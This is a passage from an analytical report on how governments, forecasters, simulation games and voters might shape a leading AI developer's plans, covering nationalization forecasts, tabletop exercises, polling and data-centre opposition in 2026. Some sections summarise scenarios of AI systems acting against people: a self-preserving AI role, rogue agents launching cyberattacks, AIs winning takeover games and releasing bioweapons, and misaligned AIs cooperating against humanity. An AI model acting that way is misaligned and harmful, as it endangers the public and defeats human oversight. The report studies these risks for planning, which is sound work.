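He expects leading scientists and officials to conclude that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, is close and will decide wars. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping novices make bioweapons, might persuade them, as might the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs. He expects officials will then refuse to let a chief executive control such a weapon, and private companies will be unable to protect it from foreign intelligence services without the state's help.

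Government-led AI development need not mean nationalization. Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the big cloud companies. In the workshop's terms, that would probably be a consortium.

Aschenbrenner's main example is COVID, which Soares also used to argue that governments can't be relied on. In February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously, and within weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had spent more than a tenth of GDP. The two readings are compatible, because Soares asked whether governments would respond wisely, while Aschenbrenner predicts only that they will respond on a huge scale, and expects the response to be late and clumsy.

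Aschenbrenner's other precedent, the atomic bomb project, was slow to start. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. A similar delay would use up most of the three years that Magma has at best. If officials started paying attention a year before transformative AI, they would probably be too late to lead the project that built it, as several workshop participants expected. Aschenbrenner says the open question is when the government will step in, and thinks earlier would be better.

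Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story month by month. Eli Lifland, who estimated Magma's chances, is one of the co-authors. The state gets involved with the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, in several steps:

- In February 2027 the President rejects nationalization on the advice of tech executives, and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department. China then steals the company's best model, and military and intelligence staff join its security team.
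- By May the contract requires security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees, including people sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they will leak.
- In August the White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to give rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger.
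- In October somebody leaks a memo saying that the newest model may be misaligned. After a public backlash, officials join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee. They consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest.

Most of these steps in *AI 2027* follow from a theft, a leak and a protest within the scenario, so the sequence could still hold if AI develops more slowly than the dates suggest. The median forecast for superhuman coders has already moved about a year and a half later. In one of the scenario's two endings, the US merges its leading AI projects.

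Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite the scenario as a prediction that the government will control key decisions about training. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's AI is already speeding up algorithmic research tenfold in June, four months before the Oversight Committee exists. If these events happened, the workshop's question would probably resolve as "no", despite the wiretaps, the clearances and the soldiers on the security team.

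### Forecasts from crowds and markets

The lowest forecasts come from Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of many volunteers. Anderson-Samways and Delaney quote its users as giving a 13% chance that a government project develops the first transformative AI. The figure is 15% on a later version of that question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). In October 2024, users answering Metaculus's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a government project a 10% chance of developing the first AGI. In July 2026, they gave a government project 11% and for-profit companies 87%.

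The gap between 13% and 34% may be smaller than it looks. A forecaster choosing between "government" and "for-profit" would probably count a company working under contract as for-profit, and perhaps a consortium of companies too. Those two arrangements account for 23 of the workshop's 34 percentage points.

The workshop's 4% covers only a takeover in the middle of building AIR-10. Forecasts are higher for government control of any AI company, whether or not it builds the first powerful system. On Metaculus's *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance of this before 2029. In June 2026, traders on a prediction market that Octagon AI tracks gave a 40% chance of US control before 2030. The page for Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US?* lists a 42% chance, given by users in January 2025, that the government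 would nationalize a top US lab by 2030.

Some of the spread among these forecasts surely reflects real disagreement, and Manifold's bettors risk only play money. But much of the spread seems to come from how the questions are worded. None of them covers a government that gains a great deal of influence without formally taking over.

### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke argued in 2024 that the most likely outcome is soft nationalization, in which the government uses one policy lever after another as its worries about national security grow, with full nationalization as a last resort. They were replying partly to Aschenbrenner, whom they read as predicting a single merged national project. They thought full nationalization unlikely because several of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars and have built their businesses around AI. American policymakers also tend to believe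 that private competition produces innovation, and would fear losing the country's lead. Most importantly, the government can probably get what it wants without taking over the companies.

They listed thirteen sets of levers, in four groups, most of them running from mild to drastic:

| Group | Milder levers | Stronger levers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Officials stationed inside the company, as at nuclear plants; research contracts | Government seats on the board; government choice of executives |
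| Operations | Reports on large training runs; checks on customers | Licences to develop AI; caps on computing power; bans on some research |
| Security | Cybersecurity rules; security clearances | Classified research; limits on where researchers may work or travel |
| Ownership | A minority stake; a special tax on AI profits | A majority stake, as in General Motors in 2009; a full buyout |

The government can combine several ways of controlling AI companies. In one hypothetical scenario, Chinese progress on autonomous weapons leads the US to put officials on company boards, demand security clearances, restrict the sharing of research and require permits for advanced chips. The companies remain private, but most people would say the government had taken a good deal of control.

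One reader objected that the term "nationalization" covers too much. Governments regulate most industries heavily without anyone calling it that, and companies that would accept monitoring might resist it under that name. The objection is fair, especially for the milder measures, but it doesn't undermine the prediction that government control will increase gradually.

Under a yes-or-no definition like the workshop's, none of this counts until both conditions hold. In the example of the White House's daily reports, the answer is still "no" even though the President can stop any training run. A minority stake would also count as "no" unless it came with control over training and a copy of the model. This matters in practice because President Trump has spoken favourably of partial government ownership of AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*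 (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Anderson-Samways and Delaney knew that their definition was strict. They tried treating government involvement as a matter of degree, but found it too hard to turn into numerical forecasts. One alternative is to ask about different degrees of control separately. The Manifold market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* priced soft nationalization of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2030 at 56% and hard nationalization at 30%. Another alternative is to ask about a single government action. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

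### What the forecasts mean for Magma

The hypothetical planner in the previous section should prepare government inspectors if the chance of a frozen world is below 60%. A world where the government leads the project is not frozen, so the workshop's average forecast implies that chance is at most 66%. Softer kinds of control, which Cheng and Katzke think more likely than a takeover, would need to account for only another six points to lower it to 60%. The planner's payoffs are made up, and inspectors might be less useful inside a secret military project, but these forecasts don't support ignoring the state.

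Much of the advice to Magma would still apply if a government led AI development. In the two most likely forms of government-led development, private companies would probably still do much of the building, so they would still need to align their models. Anderson-Samways and Delaney list protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) and algorithmic secrets as useful whoever is in charge.

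Government control would change Karnofsky's advice on using the lead more than his other advice. In his nearcast, Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months, but in a government-led project officials would make that decision. Cheng and Katzke expect the US not to slow AI development unless rivals, including China, agree to do the same. So before signing a defence contract, Magma would need to settle who can order a pause, and on what evidence. Karnofsky's nearcast has no advice on this because Magma can decide to wait on its own.

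## Simulation games in which governments and rivals make moves

A forecast can give the probability that the state will take charge of a company like Magma, but it doesn't describe what officials would try first or how a rival would respond. Tabletop games are one way to explore these questions. Players act as presidents, chief executives or even the AI itself, and each must respond to what the others do.

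### How a game runs

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a simulation game with about a dozen participants. Others played the US President and his Chief of Staff, and one man played the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable and the other players pursued their characters' goals.

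At the start, Adler rolled dice to find out what his AI valued. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. The other players presumably had to guess this from its behaviour. Players in other games lack different information. In one from RAND, a research nonprofit, they have to respond to a huge cyberattack before they know who launched it.

A facilitator has to decide quickly whether a move works and what follows from it. One player who had tried two AI games wished the results responded faithfully to people's strategies, but felt that they depended on how much time the facilitator had to improvise.

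Organisers also differ in what they record. RAND has a notetaker at every session, and its analysts compare the notes from several runs. Other reports rely on what facilitators noticed over the years.

### Agreements that don't hold

The longest-running series is *Intelligence Rising*, which a group of academics has developed since 2019. Four teams use cards and dice to play governments and companies in a game lasting four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The governments are the United States and China, and the companies are modelled on developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

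*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 of these games over four years. International agreements repeatedly emerged in the games, as did challenges to them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

Karnofsky's nearcast also includes deals, but nobody cheats on them. It gives Magma a lead of 6 to 24 months that no rival tries to shorten, whereas a team playing China in *Intelligence Rising* has a strong incentive to shorten it. If agreements are fragile and rivals steal, Magma should put more effort into security and less into plans that need a long period without interference.

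It is less clear how much weight this deserves. The academics designed the game to explore racing between states and companies, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The pattern also comes from what facilitators remember of 43 games, not from a count of how often it happened.

### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

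The organisers start there because they think major government intervention is unlikely before somebody automates AI research engineering. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. So the exercise leaves out politics for almost as long as Karnofsky does, then introduces it at about the point when Magma has to make its decisions.

Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments don't pay enough attention and the leading company ends up with the power. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have reached a third world war. Karnofsky mentions cyberattacks and military threats as measures that IAIA might recommend against dangerous projects, but in the games a government can use them against the company that is trying to be careful.

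One player's comparison of two runs comes closer to showing that a government's choices decide the outcome. In one run, the organisers made the US executive more competent, and much more worried about AI, than they expect it to be. The President led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China accepted because it would otherwise have lost the race, and even a trading partner like Brazil was afraid to back a Chinese counterproposal.

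In the other run, China was the worried and competent government and everyone else behaved as the organisers expected. The AIs won easily. China had nothing to offer a leading American company and an American government that didn't care about the risk of AI takeover. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier, although a game that starts about nine months before superintelligence leaves little time for diplomacy.

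That second run also included moves that no plan for Magma allows for. Conventional missiles destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan's monthly chip output much more important. A power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, and it began to matter who was physically at the computers writing the AI's instructions. Magma can't have such a struggle, because Karnofsky treats it as a single actor.

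Two games are a very small sample, and the organisers wrote the worried President into the script, so the pause was nearly assumed from the start. Still, only one of the two worried governments could get a pause, and the player's explanation, that America had an advantage in computing power and influence, doesn't depend on the dice. The AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Magma can wait two years at most, so it could not carry out such a plan without governments.

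The games and the scenario are not independent evidence for each other, because more than a dozen earlier exercises informed *AI 2027* and the current exercise starts from it. Playing another 30 games won't reveal a mistake about how officials behave if the games and the scenario share it.

Organisers can also change the roles in the game. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI will affect animals, adapted the exercise to animal welfare and added roles for advocates, funders and the media. This lets players represent groups outside government and industry, but one person playing the media can't show how millions of readers would react.

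### Officials in a crisis

RAND's games are shorter and centre on officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players have two hours to advise the President as members of the National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and have begun taking over factories.

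The players' advice depended mostly on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move on Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not pursue both responses at once. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could do so without the companies that make and run them. Many thought that once the agents had spread that far, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

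In the nearcast, Magma gathers evidence of danger at its own pace and uses it to argue for caution, but in RAND's game the evidence is a disaster, and nobody knows who caused it. In the first turn, the government may be preparing for war with the country whose cooperation it needs. A company that could prove within hours whether its own AI was involved would be very useful then. It would need good logs and someone in government to send them to. Neither takes much effort, but the government contact is easy to forget if one assumes that governments carry on as usual.

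Smith and colleagues set the game 12 to 18 months ahead, though, and tell players to assume that national politics is much like today's unless the scenario states otherwise. In effect, it is a nearcast in which a government is the main actor. The public comes up only if players mention it, which they did in two of the four runs. Those players worried about panic, and later about what people might do to defend themselves against the AI.

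RAND has run games of a similar design in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. The government also cannot independently judge how dangerous the model is, and has to rely on what the company chooses to reveal.

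In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety measures and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Any influence the cabinet had over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use. Karnofsky assumes that nobody will deploy a similar but less safe system during Magma's delay. If someone does, the delay no longer protects anybody, and time spent preparing power companies and hospitals for attacks looks better by comparison.

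The officials spent part of the game arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, and they found international negotiations too slow to help. Afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance, their own experts to test models, and arrangements with other countries that could start quickly. The thresholds would work much like the rehearsed trigger that one of Yudkowsky's readers suggested.

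Such lists warrant a little scepticism, because officials who have just played through a simulated emergency will nearly always ask for more preparation, and none of the players had to pay for it.

### A scenario day in Ottawa

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a related one-day event with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry attended. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the results.

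This was a discussion of scenarios more than a game of moves. Participants considered five versions of 2030:

- AI hardly improves.
- AI becomes much more capable, though not as capable as humans at everything, and society comes to depend on it in risky ways.
- Two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control.
- A single actor has it.
- Nobody can control it.

The organisers built these futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how controllable it is, and how many developers are near the frontier. The reactions of governments and publics appear mainly as a list of possible responses to each future, so the exercise can't show whether a political response would have prevented one of them, whereas a game with moves might.

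It did produce advice that a plan for one company probably wouldn't contain. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that nobody develop AI at or above human level until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They also want companies to have safeguards that stop a chief executive and a few allies from taking control of a powerful system. Karnofsky assumes that Magma is a good actor, so the nearcast gives Magma no reason to limit its own leaders. A government in that scenario can't assume this, and Magma might gain officials' trust more easily if it accepted such limits before anyone demanded them.

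### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that *AI 2027* gives its leading AI nearly godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. In the scenario's darker ending, that AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Yet the same ending has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and people with that kind of medicine should be much harder to kill with a virus.

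He roughly estimated that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop measles from spreading. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings. He did not expect a clean victory for humans, but an AI that thinks its attack may partly fail has a reason not to attack.

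Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with a reply to nearly every point. His main answer was a scenario in which the leading companies buy, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028, leaving no friendly second-strongest AI to install the filters. Even if there were one, he feared that a six-month lag would be too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the front, but he expected that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than that.

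He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which the team had kept simple partly for length. He also agreed that more time would help the defenders. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, predicting that it would be hard to say who builds the defensive tools in time.

Other readers took up both sides. Tom Davidson thought that defences and takeovers both depend on physical building work that takes years, so a gap of six months might not matter much. To him this was a reason not to merge everything into one project. Lukas Finnveden replied that several misaligned AIs might simply cooperate against humanity. Yudkowsky doubted that defences get built in time at all, and noted that even COVID had not shut down gain-of-function research. (By then President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop funding the dangerous kind, though the order left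 privately funded work alone.)

Buterin seems right about the scenario's text, since its darker ending mostly leaves out Kokotajlo's account of the mergers. But the account is plausible, and it moves the disagreement from biology to politics. Whether a second strong company survives until 2030 depends on whether regulators allow the mergers and whether governments want one champion or several.

Karnofsky includes mergers among the deals he suggests to Magma. If Buterin and Davidson are right, a merger also removes the company best placed to stop Magma's AI if it turns out to be misaligned. Magma should then prefer an agreement that leaves its competitor in business, even if that agreement is harder to enforce.

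### How far to trust the games

These games have few players, and the organisers choose them. According to RAND's table, the four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 participants in total, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND or similar organisations rather than current or former government staff. One run had nine junior analysts and one person from government. Many events also use the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what they heard but not who said it, so outsiders can't easily check whether the person playing the President had any knowledge of the presidency.

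Referees decide how the world responds, so a count of endings mostly reflects their beliefs and the starting position. If 20 of 30 games ended in catastrophe, that would not make catastrophe two-thirds likely. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page, but running more games makes it clearer what tends to happen in the game and does little to establish how likely those outcomes are in reality.

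They are much better for finding moves that a planner hadn't thought of, because the planner needs to see a move only once to ask whether the plan would survive it. Suppose players come up with a certain move in one game out of twenty. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* games is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% for four games, 79% for 30 and 89% for 43. These figures assume that the games are independent. They aren't quite, because the same facilitators run them and the starting points are similar.

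The hypothetical planner choosing between lab-internal work and government inspectors therefore can't use games to estimate the chance that politics won't change. Games are more useful for judging how much the inspectors would help if it did. In both sets of RAND games, officials couldn't judge the AI for themselves and needed the companies' help, which suggests that preparing them would be valuable. But RAND's games and the AI Futures Project's exercise start when the crisis has begun or superintelligence is months away, and by then most of what the players wished for would take too long to build, so Magma would have to start briefing officials before it had anything alarming to show them.

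## Opinion surveys, local opposition and elections

In the games, at most one player represented the public. Outside them, American voters spent much of 2026 trying to stop companies from building data centres, and in November they won nearly every local ballot on the question. It is much less clear whether any of this affects the people training the most powerful models.

### How worried Americans are

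Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans almost every year since 2021, in nearly the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 question also explained what AI programs do, so that year's results are a little less comparable. The latest survey, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The figures for adults under 30 come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

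| Percent of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Under-30s more concerned than excited | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The total has barely moved since then, although AI has improved greatly. This counts slightly against Barnett's expectation that people would react more as they watched AI get better. But respondents report only which feeling is stronger, so someone who went from slightly worried to terrified would give the same answer both times. Young adults are the exception to the flat trend, and their concern has nearly doubled since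 2022.

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The parties differ more about regulation. In the summer of 2026, 68% of adult citizens, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

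It is easy to tell a pollster that the government should do more about AI, but few voters put AI first. In an October 2026 NBC News poll, 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Politicians can ignore an opinion that two-thirds of people hold if hardly anyone votes on it, and on these figures alone, Magma could too.

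### Opposition close to home

Data centres are buildings full of computers, and the largest of them train and run AI models. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of people in Annenberg's surveys who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while views about regulation and about AI's effect on the country did not change significantly. Heavy users of AI were much less gloomy about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres almost as often (60% against 64%).

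The level of opposition depends heavily on how the pollster asks. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed in March, when Annenberg found 49%. Most of this gap is probably due to the answer options. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and in the summer a quarter of them did, whereas Gallup (2026) offered four answers, all for or against. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65% opposed among 3,200 adults. Annenberg's rise of 12 points is better evidence than any of these levels, because the same organisation ran both surveys.

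Gallup found that 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats were opposed. When it asked a parallel question about nuclear power plants, only 53% of Americans opposed having one in their area.

Half of the opponents of data centres told Gallup they were worried about the use of resources, chiefly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the small remainder were concerned about AI itself. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks wider anxiety about AI still affects how people see data centres, and Buchanan's focus groups are consistent with this view. Some participants called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

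### Who counts the blocked projects

Local opponents stopped two American data center projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to counts by the climate news site Heatmap, quoted in Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Several counts exist for 2026, but they measure different things.

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on public officials, regulatory filings and local news, and counts only projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes delays. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a third count, by a firm called Relae, of projects stopped by community pushback.

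| Who counted | What they counted | Period in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Cancelled | January to September | At least $260 billion, about half of it from July to September |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January to March | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April to June | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae | Stopped | July to September | 16 projects, $64 billion |

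For July to September, Heatmap's figure is about twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned spending. The trend is also uncertain, since Heatmap sees cancellations speeding up while Data Center Watch's total fell by nearly half in the second quarter. The number of opposition groups on Data Center Watch's list rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), but by only ten in the second.

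Relae's count provides the clearest evidence that opposition caused the cancellations. Local governments formally refused seven of its 16 projects and ended four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, which they do for many reasons. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the data centres due to open in 2026 to be late, partly because of limited power and scarce grid equipment (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*).

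The counts also don't measure how many of the cancelled projects would have been built without opposition. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, expects only about 10% of the projects now under way to be finished, according to Gizmodo. If the cancelled projects were typical, opponents prevented about $26 billion of construction, not $260 billion. The $26 billion is about 3% of the more than $800 billion that Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend in 2026. The true figure is probably higher, since people have more reason to fight a project that looks likely to be built.

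### Pauses by states and counties

States began to restrict data centres in the summer. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid.

Texas followed on 3 August, although it had long courted the industry. Republican governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection, and none of these projects may go ahead until the audit is finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Requests to join the Texas grid came to about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the state has ever recorded, and about 90% of the new requests came from data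 centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*. Developers cannot be planning to build all of that, so some of the projects the audit removes will have existed only on paper. The audit does not affect data centres that are already running, as Linklaters notes.

Counties have a harder time restricting data centres. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Hill County passed the first moratorium in Texas in May and dropped it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million. Hood County voted down two proposals after a state senator warned that it had no legal power to pass them. Bans like these may discourage builders even when they wouldn't survive in court. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a newer pattern in which governments restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one.

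### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centres, from Republicans on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters passed 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. These contests took place only where somebody cared enough to put the question on the ballot, but that alone can't easily explain 40 wins out of 41.

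More than half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is compatible with the 1% and 3% above, because those polls asked for a single top issue. Reason argues that a voter who cares most about the cost of living may oppose data centres for fear of a higher electricity bill.

The issue probably didn't decide many races. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and voted Republican anyway. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, which left little to campaign on. Abbott lost three months after ordering his pause, while Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, had also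 become more sceptical and won. The backlash seems to have changed candidates' positions in both parties more than it changed which party people voted for. That may be worse for AI companies, since they then can't rely on either party for support.

Pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). One of them, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties. Its backers included Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Winning seats may not have been their only aim. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, thinks such donors want friends in both parties so that any rules stay weak. On the other side, Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, publicised an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point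 advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

Investors sold AI shares heavily two days after the vote, partly because they feared Democrats would slow construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses threatened about 30% of the data centre capacity expected in the US in 2028.

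### How backlash could reach a frontier developer

So far, only the loss of power and land has a measured effect, counted in projects and dollars. Nobody has shown that local opposition caused a leading company to train a model later or make it smaller.

State laws have also worked mainly by withholding permits and grid connections. Legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. Anger about electricity bills doesn't obviously lead to state laws about the models themselves.

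The other routes are mostly conjecture. Penniman wants new product-liability rules for AI, and Persily thinks existing liability law could address some particular harms but not an existential risk. But in Hill County the developer used the threat of damages, and the county gave in.

AI companies might find it harder to hire as young people turn against AI. Persily says even skilled programmers at Stanford are anxious about being replaced, but a programmer with that fear might well respond by applying to an AI company.

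Threats against staff could drive some people out of the industry. They could also lead companies to shut out visitors, including outside researchers and inspectors whom a safety plan may depend on. Any estimate of the size of either effect would be guesswork.

### Does it slow the leading developers?

If backlash is slowing the leaders in AI, companies should be changing their plans, and some are at least talking about it. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the election that building in the US would be harder and that every large cloud company was thinking about building abroad. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies, estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US would now disappear.

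Another interpretation is that people are fighting the harms they can see, such as noise and water use, while AI training continues as before. More of the evidence fits this. Opponents in Gallup's survey mostly complained about resources, and Annenberg found no matching change in views of AI. Ives still expected the big companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. According to Fortune (2026), blocked projects in May amounted to between 8% and 20% of one year's capital spending, and the rating agency Moody's thought a chip shortage was the more serious limit. Leading companies also continue to attract funding. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reported that in August Nvidia guaranteed more than $100 billion for an 8-gigawatt project in Ohio that will power OpenAI.

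Both readings may be right at different times. The pauses in New York and Texas don't affect data centres that are already running, and the capacity UBS thought was in danger is due in 2028. A company a year from transformative AI, like Magma, would train it on machines that already exist or are nearly ready. The backlash would affect Magma later, when it wanted to run huge numbers of copies of the AI to find security holes or do safety research. The Ohio project will be a good test because it is half the size of everything American developers planned to open in 2026, and the state has just elected a governor who campaigned against data centres.

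### What voters could do to Magma's plan

Karnofsky wants to slow dangerous projects, but a moratorium on data centres slows careful ones too. New York's applies above 50 megawatts regardless of how careful the owner is, so a rule like it treats Magma and its most reckless competitor alike. It may also push new sites to countries where no inspector can visit. If it delays all American companies but not foreign ones, Magma's lead over its foreign rivals shrinks, leaving it less time for safety work.

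Public pressure could also make inspection possible. Most Republicans and most Democrats want more regulation, so a legislator who proposed safety tests for powerful models would have some public support. Penniman wants a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before companies release them, and Persily suggests testing and the reporting of incidents. Texas has started collecting some of the information that IAIA would need, through an audit that records who owns each planned data centre and where its power will come from. The audit doesn't cover what the computers will be used for, but a state that can refuse a grid connection could also ask for that.

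In the planner's table, inspectors are valuable in the reacting world because the government wants to know what AI models are doing. The governments that reacted in 2026 mostly wanted to know about electricity and water. Their reactions make a frozen world less likely, but they don't yet make model inspectors as useful as they are in the table, so the planner shouldn't move all the money to inspectors on this evidence.

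The speed of the change is a better reason to adjust Karnofsky's advice. Data centres went from a minor issue in 2025 to one that most voters counted as a major factor in 2026, much faster than the six to ten years that activists expect a big reform to take, and well within Magma's three years. Magma's decision about when to train would probably stay the same, but it will need permits for whatever it builds next. In exchange for those permits, it could offer to let inspectors see what runs inside its data centres, while the governors it has to ask are still deciding on their rules.

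## Studies of job loss and political behaviour

People who fought data centres in 2026 mostly complained about water and electricity. Losing a job to AI would presumably upset them more. Economists have good evidence that earlier job losses from Chinese imports and industrial robots changed how people voted. But the changes took years to appear, and Magma has three years at most.

### Chinese imports and American elections

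China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories that made the same goods closed. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied how this affected politics. It scored each local job market by how much Chinese imports grew in the industries that employed people there at the start. A town full of furniture factories would score much higher than one where most people worked at a university or hospital.

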